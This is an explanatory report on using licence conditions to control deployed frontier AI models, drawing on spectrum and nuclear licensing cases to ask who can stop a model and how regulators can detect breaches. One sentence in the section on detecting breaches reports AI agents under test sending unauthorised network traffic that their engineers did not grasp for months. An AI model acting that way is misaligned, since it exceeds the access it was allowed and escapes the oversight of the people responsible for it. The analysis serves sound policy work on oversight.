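# Licence conditions as a tool for controlling deployed AI systems

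## What is a licence condition, and when does it work?

A licence is official permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. Governments license banks, airlines, radio stations and electricity suppliers, often under another name, such as permit, certificate or authorisation. A licence usually comes with conditions, which are duties the holder must keep meeting for as long as the licensed activity lasts. A regulator that finds a breach can fine the holder, tighten the conditions or withdraw the licence. Since at least 2023, researchers, legislators and some company heads have proposed such licences for frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. What these licences could achieve depends partly on ordinary licensing law and partly on who can physically switch off a running model.

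### What sets a licence apart

Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, define a permit as an agency's discretionary permission, granted under statutory powers and subject to court review, to do something that a statute would otherwise prohibit. They place permits between exemptions, which require no permission, and outright prohibitions, which allow none. The US *Administrative Procedure Act* (as reproduced by the National Archives) defines "license" broadly, to include any agency certificate, approval, registration or "other form of permission". Its definition of "licensing" covers renewing, amending, conditioning, suspending and revoking a license as well as granting one.

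A general law, such as the law against fraud, binds everyone, and nobody has to apply for permission first. The state has to find and prove an offence, and the company usually keeps trading in the meantime. A licensed activity is illegal until the regulator approves it, so the regulator controls a permission the company needs every day. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes the difference as one of timing. Ordinary enforcement penalises a company after the fact, whereas under a deployment licence a developer would need permission before releasing a model widely, and would keep that permission only while it could show compliance with safety standards. The contrast is not absolute, since the paper also notes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission can bar people from serving as directors of public companies, although directors need no licence.

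Contracts can impose very similar duties, but only on developers that sign them. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, treat contracts as a middle step in AI oversight, between voluntary publication and statute. A contract can give an outsider the power to stop a model, and a law makes that arrangement last. They point out that banking supervision also began by agreement among the banks.

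Software licences, by contrast, are private contracts in which the owner of a program or model sets terms for its users. But a law can require a provider to revoke one. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a California law that requires an AI provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the system's ability to label its output as AI-made.

Product approval is easier to confuse with licensing. *Certified Safe* (2024) defines approval regulation as a rule that a firm cannot legally sell a product until a regulator approves it on the basis of safety experiments. The United States regulates aircraft designs and medicines this way. The regulator judges the product at one moment, while an operating licence covers what the holder does from then on. In practice regulators mix the two. The American aviation and drug agencies, for example, both keep monitoring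 products after approval. Continued monitoring matters more than usual for AI because the provider may change the model while customers are using it. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) therefore proposes a continuing authorisation that a regulator could suspend or revoke after a serious incident, or if the system had changed beyond its approved scope.

### One condition, taken apart

Suppose a ferry company's licence requires it to keep its boats in port whenever the harbour wind gauge reads above 60 kilometres an hour, until the reading has stayed below that level for an hour. The company must send the regulator the gauge readings and its departure times by noon the next day. The regulator may fine it £5,000 for each sailing in breach, and may suspend the licence after three breaches in a year.

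The condition has four parts: a trigger (the gauge reading), a duty (stay in port), proof of compliance (the readings and departure times) and a consequence of breach (the fine, then suspension). Each is easy to get wrong. If the trigger were "dangerous weather", the company and the regulator would argue about whether each gale qualified. Without those records, the regulator would learn of a breach only from a passenger's complaint or a sinking. If the only consequence were permanent loss of the licence, an island might lose its only ferry over a single breach, and the company would know that the regulator was unlikely to impose that penalty.

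Some conditions apply from the day the licence is granted, whether or not a particular event occurs. A duty to stay insured, for example, is triggered by holding the licence. A reporting duty requires the holder to tell the regulator about specified events or data within a set time, so the report is itself the required action.

### Standard terms, individual terms and changes

Regulators rarely write each licence from scratch. According to *Energy licences and guidance* from Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, an energy company there must meet the standard conditions for its activity plus any special conditions of its own. The contents list of the Gas and Electricity Markets Authority's *Standard conditions of Load Control Licence* includes operational capability, financial responsibility, a continuing "fit and proper" requirement, information for the regulator and cyber security.

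Standard licence conditions can apply differently to different companies. According to Ofgem's *Supply licence guide* (2017), some conditions apply only to suppliers with more than a certain number of customers, for example 250,000. Ofgem can also issue directions, which are time-limited changes to the licence for the whole market or for one supplier, and derogations, which release a supplier from a particular duty. It can do either only where the licence provides for it, so a regulator that may later want to treat one company differently has to allow for that when it first writes the licence.

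The agency must also choose how closely to examine each applicant. Biber and Ruhl distinguish general permits, which let a whole class of activity go ahead unless the agency objects, from specific permits, which require the agency to study one applicant and tailor the terms. They favour general permits where each activity carries little risk, because tailoring costs both sides money and burdens small firms most. ACUS's *Designing Federal Permitting Programs* (2015), a recommendation from the US government's advisory body on administrative procedure, also covers hybrids of the two. Frontier models seem suited to specific permits because they are few and potentially very harmful, though this would burden new entrants.

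Variation means changing the conditions of a licence already in force, such as lowering the ferry's wind limit to 50. To change its supply licences, Ofgem must hold a statutory consultation of at least 28 days, make a decision, and then give at least 56 days' notice before the change takes effect. Affected companies have 20 working days to appeal. The consultation and notice periods alone take at least twelve weeks. That is tolerable for electricity tariffs but probably too slow for AI safeguards, the measures that stop or limit harmful use of a model. *Certified Safe* was already reporting in 2024 that many new methods of defeating safeguards were published every month. An AI licence that relied on variation alone would always be out of date, which is an argument for conditions that refer to a standard the regulator can update, or for a power to issue quick directions.

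Suspension withdraws a licence temporarily, in whole or in part, and revocation withdraws it permanently. The *Administrative Procedure Act* requires American federal agencies to give the holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply before doing either, unless the breach was wilful or public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. A licence can also expire, but if the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal in time, the same Act keeps the old licence valid until the agency decides. A slow agency can therefore leave outdated terms in force well past their end date.

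### How a frontier model reaches its users

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers store the weights in what is effectively a single file, and *Certified Safe* treats obtaining that file as equivalent to training the model. To use the weights, someone has to load them onto specialised chips in a data centre, which may belong to the developer or to a compute provider, a company that rents out such machines.

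Most business customers never receive the file containing a model's weights. They connect through an API, a channel that lets their software send requests to a model on the provider's computers and receive the answers. When a bank's customer types a question into the bank's help page, the bank's application sends it through the API to the model in the data centre, then displays the reply. Members of the public can also use the developer's own chatbot. The remaining option is for the developer to publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight".

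Several companies may therefore stand between a model and the person using it. Amazon and Google, for instance, offer Anthropic's models through their own cloud services. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) distinguishes the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it, the end user, and the person who modifies it afterwards. Perez lists six sites at which someone could halt a running AI system, from the model itself down to the electricity supply, and finds that a halt at any one of them is partial. The table simplifies that list and adds the open-weight case.

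| Point on the route | Who usually controls it | What they can switch off | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on the provider's servers | Developer, or a cloud company serving the model | The model, for everyone they serve | Copies that others hold |
| Data centre | Compute provider or the developer itself | The machines running the model | The same model on other machines |
| API | Whoever serves the model | One access key, one customer, or all of them | Service to other customers; a blocked customer may turn to another model |
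| Customer application | The business customer | Its own application and that application's access to tools | The model, for everyone else |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever holds the copy | That copy | Every other copy |

API controls are already in daily use. Ansari examined Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and found that all four control access by customer or project and limit how much each can use. Anthropic's documented steps against abuse range from slowing a customer down to suspending and then terminating its access. A business that uses a hosted model has much less control. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) audited what such a business controls and found that this includes its own data and potentially logs of inputs and outputs, but not the weights or the servers. The vendor may also update the model while the business is using it.

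AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as email or a web browser, complicate this. Perez points out that stopping the model prevents new output, but instructions it has already issued may still be carried out. Shutting down the model also can't recall a message it has sent or a payment it has completed.

### Four tests

The following sections organise the evidence around four questions: whether the regulator can see a breach, whether the holder can comply, whether the regulator will really use the sanction, and whether the activity can carry on without the licence. These questions are not a doctrine that courts or regulators apply.

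Breaches are harder to see with a hosted model than with a ferry, which sails in public, because the model runs on private machines and the provider holds the logs. *Certified Safe* names some breaches that an outsider would struggle to notice: a firm could use a model internally without permission, leave out a required safeguard, or serve a different model from the one the regulator approved. Regulators in other industries rely heavily on information from the companies themselves. Ofgem, for example, collects monthly and quarterly data from energy suppliers and expects them to report their own failures. This approach catches only the problems that the company itself has understood. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents under test in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Even with an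 honest company, a duty to report incidents promptly would have produced little information in those two months. Breaches are harder still to see when the weights have been downloaded because, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains, even the developer has no central point from which to observe use. Hidden markers in a model's output and monitoring of publicly hosted copies provide some of the missing information.

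Whether a licence holder can comply with a condition depends on what it can control. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez reports that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A bank that uses a model through an API could not meet a condition requiring it to repair flaws in that model. Even the developer may be unable to achieve a required result. Anderljung and colleagues count the difficulty of robustly preventing misuse among the basic problems of regulating frontier models. A company can run a specified safeguard and repair it within a set time, but it cannot guarantee that nobody will ever get round it.

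Perez had two language models code 1,213 incidents from a public database to find out what is usually missing when harmful AI isn't stopped. In about 80 per cent of the incidents, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, the gap for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal or institutional, such as a lack of clear authority to act. For physical harms and for agents, it was mostly technical. The percentages are rough, because the coding is automated and the database is not a random sample. The distinction is still useful, because a licence can supply authority directly but can supply technical capacity only by requiring the company to build it.

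A regulator may also have a legal power to suspend a licence but be unable or unwilling to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". They distinguish technical control, whether anyone can stop the system, from institutional control, whether identifiable people have the information, independence and time to decide to stop it. Regulators may understandably hesitate to suspend a service that customers or the government depend on. California's S.B. 1047, an AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether shutting a model down might disrupt critical infrastructure. A regulator that cannot follow a company's technical argument will also find it hard to overrule the company. Penalties that rise in steps make the threat of enforcement more credible, and so does a plan to keep serving customers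 if the holder loses its licence.

Open-weight models do worst on the last question. An unlicensed ferry is visible and the police can seize it. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a company that hosts its own model can monitor use, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model. A regulator can therefore order it to do any of these. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer do any of them for that copy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that nobody can roll back all existing copies.

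Researchers disagree about how much control remains over open-weight models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that governments can still intervene because running such a model at scale takes specialised computing power, mostly in large centralised clusters. But *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on a cluster that nobody monitors. Both can be right because they concern different harms. Cutting off access to large data centres would hamper an unlicensed service with millions of users, but it might do nothing to stop a small group that needs only one copy of the model.

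That disagreement matters more now that open models have improved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the lead of the best closed models over the best open ones had shrunk since January 2025, to an estimated less than a year on prominent benchmarks. When a developer intends to publish a model's weights, only the conditions that must be met before publication have real force, because afterwards the regulator has very little left to suspend.

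## How do spectrum licences bind operators after they are granted?

Two radio transmitters that use the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other, which can make both signals useless. Governments therefore license the radio spectrum, the range of frequencies that carries broadcasts, phone calls and mobile data. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses commercial users in the United States, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, does so in the United Kingdom. Conditions on frequency, place and power are enough to prevent interference. Mobile licences often also require the operator to build a network and serve people by a deadline, because spectrum is scarce and valuable, and a company could otherwise buy a licence just to resell it later or to keep it from a rival.

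### What the FCC can do to a licence

Since 1927, American law has let companies use radio frequencies without owning them. The U.S. Congress's *United States Radio Act of 1927* (1927) provided for the use of channels "but not the ownership thereof", and the U.S. Code's *License for radio communication or transmission of energy* (2014) keeps that wording. A licence creates no right beyond its terms, conditions and period. A company that loses its licence therefore has a weaker complaint than a landowner whose land the state takes.

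Licences run for fixed terms. Under the Communications Act, as published by GovInfo, a broadcasting licence lasts at most eight years, and the FCC may renew it if that would serve the public interest. Other wireless licences usually last at most ten years, although *Termination of authorizations*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), allows longer terms in some bands. A holder that does not apply for renewal in time loses the licence on its expiry date.

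A licence holder also needs the FCC's permission to sell its licence. GovInfo's notes to the Act record a 1952 amendment that barred any transfer without an FCC finding. The FCC judges the buyer as if the buyer had applied for the licence, and can attach new conditions when it approves the sale.

The FCC can modify a licence during its term if it judges that this would serve the public interest. Under the U.S. Code's *Modification by Commission of station licenses or construction permits; burden of proof*, it must first give the holder written reasons and at least 30 days to protest, or less where life or property is at risk. If there is a hearing, the FCC has to prove its case. On paper, this process is much quicker than changing an energy supply licence, which takes Ofgem twelve weeks or more. The FCC also doesn't need the holder's agreement. In *Peoples Broadcasting Co. v. United States*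 (1953), a case about a national plan for television channels, the D.C. Circuit held that the FCC could modify a licence without an application from its holder.

Revoking a licence is harder. The FCC must order the holder to show why it should keep the licence, normally allow at least 30 days for a response, hold a hearing unless the holder waives it, and carry the burden of proof. The grounds in the U.S. Code's *Administrative sanctions* include knowingly false statements and wilful or repeated failure to operate as the licence sets out. "Wilful" means that the holder acted deliberately, whether or not it meant to break a rule, and a breach that continues for more than one day counts as repeated. The FCC can also order a holder to stop a breach or fine the holder, though companies have argued in court that they are entitled to a jury trial before the FCC fines them.

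### Licences that end by themselves

A licence can end without most of that procedure if the holder misses a construction deadline. Under the eCFR's *Construction and coverage requirements*, a licence terminates "without specific Commission action" on the day the deadline passes if the holder has not met its coverage duty, so there is no order to show cause or revocation hearing. A holder that has complied must notify the FCC within 15 days of the deadline. APCO International's *FCC Construction Requirements and Auto Termination*, a guide from an association of public-safety communications staff, explains that a holder can lose a single frequency, a single location or the entire licence this way.

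The eCFR's *Construction requirements* sets the targets for each band. The table lists the targets for mobile services in four bands, as percentages of the population. In all four, a licence holder that misses the final target loses its licence for the area concerned and cannot regain it.

| Band | First target | Final target | Effect of missing the first target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 MHz | 40% in each licence area within 6 years | 75% in each area within 12 years | Final deadline comes two years earlier |
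| 2 GHz (known as AWS-4) | 40% across all the holder's areas within 4 years | 70% in each area within 7 years | Final deadline comes one year earlier |
| 3.45 GHz | 45% in each area within 4 years | 80% in each area within 8 years | Final deadline comes one year earlier |
| 3.7 GHz | 45% in each area within 8 years | 80% in each area within 12 years | Final deadline comes two years earlier |

These sanctions are graduated, so an operator does not lose its network for missing a single target. Under some 700 MHz licences, even the final sanction lets the holder keep the areas it serves and removes only the rest. Other companies then get 30 days to apply for the removed areas before the original holder may apply again. Whoever takes over an area has a year to cover all of it.

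The holder certifies its own compliance. It files electronic coverage maps and technical documents, and may count people as served only in the census tracts, or similar small areas, where it provides a signal and offers service. In some other bands the holder must instead provide "substantial service", which the regulation defines as service that is "sound, favorable and substantially above a level of mediocre service". This definition is vague enough that a company and its regulator could disagree for a long time about whether the company has met it.

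To get an extension, a licence holder must apply before the deadline and show that the delay was beyond its control. The FCC does not accept a failure to raise money, a failure to order equipment in time, or a plan to sell the licence as grounds. But it can waive its own rules where it finds unusual circumstances and a public interest in doing so, so how strictly automatic termination binds holders depends on how willing the FCC is to refuse waivers.

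### Britain's negotiated coverage targets

In Britain, the *Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006* lets Ofcom revoke or vary a licence by written notice to the holder, or by a general notice to a class of licences, as long as the change is "objectively justifiable". Ofcom must give reasons and let the holder respond. The 2013 text of the Act's schedule, *Procedure for wireless telegraphy licences*, gives the holder one month to do so, but lets Ofcom choose the period if the holder has broken a term of the licence. Ofcom's auctioned mobile licences typically have no end date, so Ofcom has to act to take them away. After an initial period, often 20 years, it can take the spectrum back on five years' notice if it needs to reorganise the band.

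Britain's best-known coverage conditions came from a 2020 agreement between the government and the four mobile network operators. They agreed on the Shared Rural Network, a programme to extend 4G coverage in the countryside with about £1 billion of private and public money. Ofcom wrote the operators' commitments into their licences and in return dropped coverage duties it had planned to attach to new licences in an auction. Each operator had to cover 88 per cent of the UK's land area by the end of June 2024, and must cover 90 per cent by the end of January 2027. The wider programme aimed for 95 per cent coverage from at least one operator by the end of 2025.

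These targets are based on land area, whereas most of the American ones are based on population. The difference matters because an operator can reach 75 per cent of a population without covering most of the countryside. Negotiation also makes a condition easier to defend, because an operator that volunteered for a target cannot easily argue later that it was unreasonable.

### EchoStar sells before it loses

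EchoStar, a satellite and wireless company, seriously tested the American deadlines. In 2019 DISH Network, now an EchoStar subsidiary, was buying the Boost Mobile brand as part of the merger between T-Mobile and Sprint. DISH promised to build its own national 5G network and asked for more time to meet the deadlines on several of its licences. In September 2020 the FCC extended the deadlines and made those promises conditions of the licences.

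The FCC confirmed in October 2023 that DISH had met its June 2023 targets, according to Octus, a financial news service. SpaceX later disputed this, citing satellite measurements of radio power in the 2 GHz band. EchoStar asked for more time again in September 2024. Communications Daily's *EchoStar Expected to Get FCC OK to Pursue Spectrum Deals* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the FCC opened proceedings on EchoStar's use of the 2 GHz band for satellite service and on the extensions it had received for its 5G network.

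Most of EchoStar's 600 MHz licences had a build-out deadline of 14 June 2025. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) on the later sale to AT&T records that EchoStar reported some of them as built and requested extensions for the rest. In the same weeks, EchoStar withheld interest payments from its lenders, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was considering bankruptcy.

The inquiry led EchoStar to sell licences without the FCC revoking any. In August 2025 EchoStar agreed to sell its 600 MHz and 3.45 GHz licences to AT&T for about $23 billion, and in September it agreed to sell others to SpaceX for $17 billion. On the day EchoStar announced the SpaceX deal, the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, wrote that he had directed staff to find that the company had satisfied its construction duties.

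The FCC approved both sales on 12 May 2026. Capacity's *FCC approves $40bn EchoStar spectrum sale to AT&T and SpaceX* (2026) put their combined value at $42.6 billion. T-Mobile had asked the FCC to cancel the unbuilt 600 MHz licences so that EchoStar would not profit from them unjustly. The FCC refused, reasoning that its rules do not prohibit selling unbuilt 600 MHz licences and that EchoStar's were still active. Under the regulation, however, a request for more time keeps a licence active after its deadline only if the holder attributes the delay to something outside its control. By setting new deadlines for AT&T, the FCC avoided having to decide whether EchoStar's requests met this condition.

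AT&T must now cover 40 per cent of the people in its 600 MHz areas within three years of completing its purchase of the licences from EchoStar, and 75 per cent within five. By the tenth year it must cover 75 per cent in each area separately or lose the licence for that area. In a press release, the FCC (2026) described this timetable as years faster than AT&T had requested or the rules ordinarily require after an auction. But the deadlines restarted when the sale closed in July 2026, so AT&T's last one falls in 2036, eleven years after EchoStar's final deadline for most of these licences.

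SpaceX plans to connect phones directly to satellites, but satellites and ground masts cannot use the same frequencies in the same place without severe interference. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) on that sale therefore replaces the duty to build masts with performance targets. By the end of November 2029, for example, people outdoors must be able to get a signal of a specified quality 70 per cent of the time across 90 per cent of each licence area. By 2036 the signal must be stronger and available 90 per cent of the time. SpaceX must also meet targets for upload speed and efficient use of the spectrum. If it misses the interim targets, its final deadline can become up to three years earlier. If FCC staff determine that it has missed the final targets in a licence area, the licence for that area terminates.

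Meanwhile, many of the companies that had built EchoStar's network said it was refusing to pay them. *Capacity* put the unpaid tower contracts at more than $9 billion. The FCC approved the sales on condition that EchoStar put $2.4 billion into a trust fund for claims that the parties had settled or a court had decided. EchoStar objected that such a condition was illegal. On 30 June 2026 DISH Wireless, the subsidiary that had signed the contracts, filed for bankruptcy. According to a court document, another EchoStar company might claim $8.8 billion from the fund for a loan. On 30 July, two days after EchoStar created the fund, the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) excluded such claims. The FCC could act so quickly because its May orders had reserved the power to change the fund's terms.

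The threat to EchoStar's licences probably helped move spectrum to companies that would use it. EchoStar presented the AT&T sale as a step towards resolving the FCC's inquiries, and AT&T had the 3.45 GHz frequencies working at 23,000 sites within weeks, under a lease that began before the sale was approved. Cancelling the licences and auctioning them again might have left the frequencies idle for longer. But the result is weak as enforcement, because EchoStar is receiving tens of billions of dollars for its licences, including some for which it had built no network, and the independent network that the conditions were meant to create is being dismantled. Other holders of valuable licences could reasonably conclude that they can sell them if a deadline gets too close.

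### China Telecom Americas loses its authority

China Telecom Americas, the US arm of a Chinese state-owned carrier, lost its authorisation to operate as a carrier, which section 214 of the Communications Act requires companies to obtain before they carry calls and data as a public service. This was not a spectrum licence, so the case did not involve construction deadlines or the revocation procedure for radio stations.

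In April 2020 several government departments recommended revoking the company's authority, and the FCC ordered the company to explain why it should keep it. The FCC revoked the authority in October 2021 and gave the company 60 days to stop the services concerned. It found that the Chinese government could control the company and use its place in American networks to spy on or disrupt communications. It also found that the company had wilfully broken two of the five promises it had made to the US government in 2007. Keeping those promises was an express condition of its international authorisation.

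The company argued that it should have had a fuller hearing than an exchange of written submissions. The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed in December 2022 and upheld the revocation. The FCC had taken about eighteen months to go from its first order to revocation, and the court took another fourteen to rule, although the revocation had already taken effect by then. A regulator dealing with a dangerous fault in an AI model would need the power to suspend the licence while a case like this was under way.

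The FCC had less reason to hesitate with China Telecom Americas than with EchoStar, which had about 7.5 million wireless subscribers and large debts. China Telecom Americas' customers could switch to other carriers, and the government's security agencies wanted the company out of the US market.

### Why outsiders could check

Coverage is unusually easy for outsiders to check. A radio signal leaves the operator's premises, so a competitor with the right equipment can measure it, as SpaceX did from orbit. The FCC also publishes licences and construction filings in an online register, where anyone can compare a licence holder's deadline with the construction it has reported.

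SpaceX challenged EchoStar's coverage claims, T-Mobile asked for cancellation, and an association of rural operators wanted the FCC to reclaim and auction some of the licences. These rivals had good reasons to scrutinise EchoStar's claims, but their complaints were hardly neutral. SpaceX later bought the band it had complained about, and T-Mobile competes with AT&T. A regulator can use such complaints as leads, but it still has to check them.

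Even when a licence sets a numerical target, parties can disagree about what evidence is needed to show that the operator has met it. T-Mobile wanted AT&T to prove its 600 MHz coverage with drive tests, in which a vehicle measures the signal along roads. The FCC declined and will rely on the maps and documents that AT&T files. It was stricter with SpaceX. The company must submit a plan for verifying its performance at least nine months before the first deadline, then supply measurements or customer data within six months of each deadline.

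An AI regulator could copy the numerical targets, the public register and the practice of agreeing in advance how to measure compliance. Outside checking would work only for models the public can use, because competitors and researchers can test those models' safeguards much as SpaceX measured EchoStar's signal.

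## How do energy licences govern daily operation?

Nobody outside a nuclear power station can tell whether its emergency generators would start. Nuclear regulators therefore write detailed operating limits into each licence, require operators to report serious faults within hours, and post their own inspectors at the plant. Household energy suppliers only buy gas and electricity and resell them, but millions of people depend on these suppliers every day, so a regulator that closes one needs another supplier to take on its customers.

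### Operating limits in a reactor's licence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) limits each licence to 40 years before any renewal and lets the NRC attach any conditions it considers necessary. The most detailed conditions are the technical specifications, which *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5* (Lochbaum, 2013) describes as Appendix A to the operating licence.

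These specifications come from the plant's safety analysis, a study of how the reactor would behave in various accidents. The analysis holds only if the plant stays within its assumptions, so the specifications turn those assumptions into limits. In an example from the NRC, the analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, so the specifications set that as the limit. The operator proposes the specifications in its application and the NRC approves them.

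The eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* distinguishes several kinds of limit. Safety limits are set on measurements to protect the barriers that hold in radioactive material. An operator that exceeds one must shut the reactor down and cannot restart it until the NRC agrees. Limiting conditions for operation set the minimum equipment that must be working, and an operator that falls below the minimum must either shut down or follow remedial steps that the specifications allow. The operator must also test its equipment regularly. Otherwise, a standby generator could break and leave the plant below the minimum for months before anyone noticed.

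The regulation also requires limiting conditions for instruments that detect deterioration in the reactor's cooling circuit, equipment that the safety analysis relies on to control an accident, and anything that experience or a risk calculation has shown to be significant for public safety.

### When an emergency generator fails

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its cooling pumps need electricity even if the grid fails. Plants therefore keep emergency diesel generators, commonly two for each reactor. Either one can power the essential equipment. According to an NRC letter to operators, limiting conditions generally require all such duplicate equipment to be working, so that the plant can survive any single failure. If one generator is broken, the plant can still cope with an accident, but only if the other starts.

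The NRC's standard technical specifications for Westinghouse-designed reactors give the operator this timetable. Individual plants' licences can differ.

| Deadline | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| 1 hour after the generator fails | Check that power from the grid is available, and check again every 8 hours |
| Typically 24 hours | Establish that the other generator does not have the same fault, or test it |
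| 72 hours | Repair the broken generator |
| 6 hours after missing the repair deadline | Stop the nuclear reaction, leaving the reactor hot |
| 36 hours after missing the repair deadline | Cool the reactor to below about 93°C, known as cold shutdown |

The operator therefore has up to 108 hours between the failure and cold shutdown. If both generators fail, it has only two hours to get one working before the shutdown timetable begins. The NRC also lets some plants calculate a longer repair time, up to 30 days, based on the risk at that moment.

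Letting a reactor run for three days with a broken safety system can be reasonable, because shutting it down has its own risks. The NRC's *Issue 59* compared the two options for a plant with degraded safety equipment. A plant that keeps running is in danger only if something else goes wrong, whereas the shutdown itself can interrupt the supply of feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor. The result depended mainly on how likely a shutdown was to cause such an interruption. The data behind the analysis included 39 losses of feedwater in 66 plant-years, or about one per plant every 20 months.

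Nobody can write a timetable for every possible failure, so one plant's specifications, published by the NRC, include a default. If the plant cannot meet a condition and the specifications do not cover the circumstances, it must start shutting down immediately and reach cold shutdown within the following 36 hours. An unforeseen problem therefore gives the operator no extra time. In an emergency, however, an operator may depart from the specifications to protect the public.

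### Reports within hours, then within 60 days

The NRC requires immediate reports because it may have to act at once to protect the public and because it needs accurate information when people are worried. The eCFR's *§ 50.72 Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* sets the deadlines. An operator that declares an emergency must tell the NRC immediately after it tells state and local agencies, and within an hour of the declaration. For other events, the deadline is one, four or eight hours.

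A nuclear plant operator has one hour to report that it has used the emergency exception to its technical specifications. It has four hours to report that it has begun a shutdown the specifications require, or that it plans a press release about a safety matter. It has eight hours to report events such as serious damage to the plant's safety barriers and faults that could have prevented a safety system from working. The same three deadlines appear in the eCFR under Part 53, a newer set of rules for reactors.

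During an event, the operator must also immediately report any plant behaviour that it does not understand. This duty helps with problems that a company has noticed but cannot yet explain, although it begins only after something else has triggered a report.

In the generator example, an operator that finishes the repair within 72 hours would not normally have to telephone the NRC, because the rule excludes the failure of a single component if its duplicate was available. If the operator has to start shutting down, it must call within four hours. If it completes the shutdown, the eCFR's *§ 50.73 Licensee event report system* requires it to submit a written report within 60 days of discovering the event. The operator must also submit a written report if it keeps running past the deadline, because the specifications prohibit that.

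The written report must explain what failed and why, how the operator discovered it, what part human error played and what the operator will do to prevent a repeat. It must name the manufacturer and model of each failed component, which lets other operators check whether they own the same part. It must also list any similar events at the plant that the operator knows of. Someone who understands reactors but has never seen this one should be able to follow the report.

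The NRC publishes the immediate notifications on most working days, as the index of NRC's *Event Notification Reports for 2025* (2025) shows. It has also tried to limit their number. NRC's *Reporting requirements for nuclear power reactors and independent spent fuel storage installations* (2000) removed duties to report events of "little or no safety significance". In September 2026 the agency proposed revising the rules on non-emergency reports again and reducing routine reporting, according to gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026). Fewer trivial reports make the important ones easier to notice, but a serious fault may first appear as several minor ones, as it did at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

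### Changes an operator can make alone

A power station changes constantly as its owner replaces parts and rewrites procedures. If the NRC had to approve every change, it would spend much of its time on trivial requests, and operators might put off useful improvements. But if no changes needed approval, the station could gradually become a plant the NRC had never assessed.

The eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments* requires nuclear plant operators to compare each change with the plant's safety analysis. The operator must get a licence amendment from the NRC before making a change that would alter the technical specifications or meet any of eight criteria. Four of the criteria cover changes that would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency or consequences of an accident, or in the likelihood or consequences of an equipment malfunction. The others cover new types of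 accident, malfunctions with new results, changes to the design limits of the barriers around the fuel, and departures from the approved methods of analysis.

If an operator replaced a worn-out pump with an identical one, the change would pass all eight tests. A pump with new control software might fail them if the safety analysis had assumed that the pump and its duplicate would fail separately, and a software fault could stop both at once.

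The operator applies these tests itself. It must keep a written evaluation explaining why a change needed no approval, and send the NRC a summary of its changes at least every 24 months, so the NRC may learn of a bad decision long after the operator has acted on it. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant between 2009 and 2011, relying largely on this rule to do so without prior approval of the new design. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked. Inspections found unexpected wear in thousands of tubes, and the company closed the plant permanently in 2013. The NRC might also have missed the design error, but the rule did not require it to review the design beforehand.

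The NRC's proposal *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, announced in July 2026, would give operators more freedom. They could use numerical risk estimates to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of malfunctions. They could also change their methods of analysis without a review if they had adopted an acceptable programme for checking their models. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) adds that licence renewals would last 40 years instead of 20, which would give the NRC fewer occasions to re-examine old plants.

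Numbers could make "minimal" less a matter of opinion. But an operator would gain more control over both the plant and the methods used to show that it is safe, so the NRC would find the operator's conclusions harder to check.

Both 2026 proposals implement an executive order of May 2025. The order gave the NRC 18 months to finish rewriting its rules (NRC, *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*). The first major change to the reactor rules under the order became final only in October 2026 (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*). It concerned the test data that applicants for new reactors may use.

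In September two senior Democrats in Congress, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, questioned whether the NRC had assessed the combined effect of 27 rulemakings. In their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they also asked what decline in performance would lead the NRC to restore a requirement it had removed. Their question about the combined effect is reasonable, because each change could look harmless by itself while together they left the agency knowing much less about the plants it regulates.

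### Inspectors on site, and what they missed at Davis-Besse

Besides relying on reports, the NRC has long posted resident inspectors, usually at least two, at each operating nuclear power station. They work there full time, watch tests, read the operators' logs and examine a sample of the changes the plant has made without prior approval. The plant must give them the same access as its employees, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is on the way. The NRC reassigns inspectors after a few years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

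At Davis-Besse, the technical specifications allowed no leakage through the walls of the reactor's cooling circuit. But the operator could measure only the total water escaping from the system, and the specifications allowed up to one US gallon a minute from unidentified sources. Water containing boric acid leaked through a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel at a rate far below that limit, and the acid ate into the steel.

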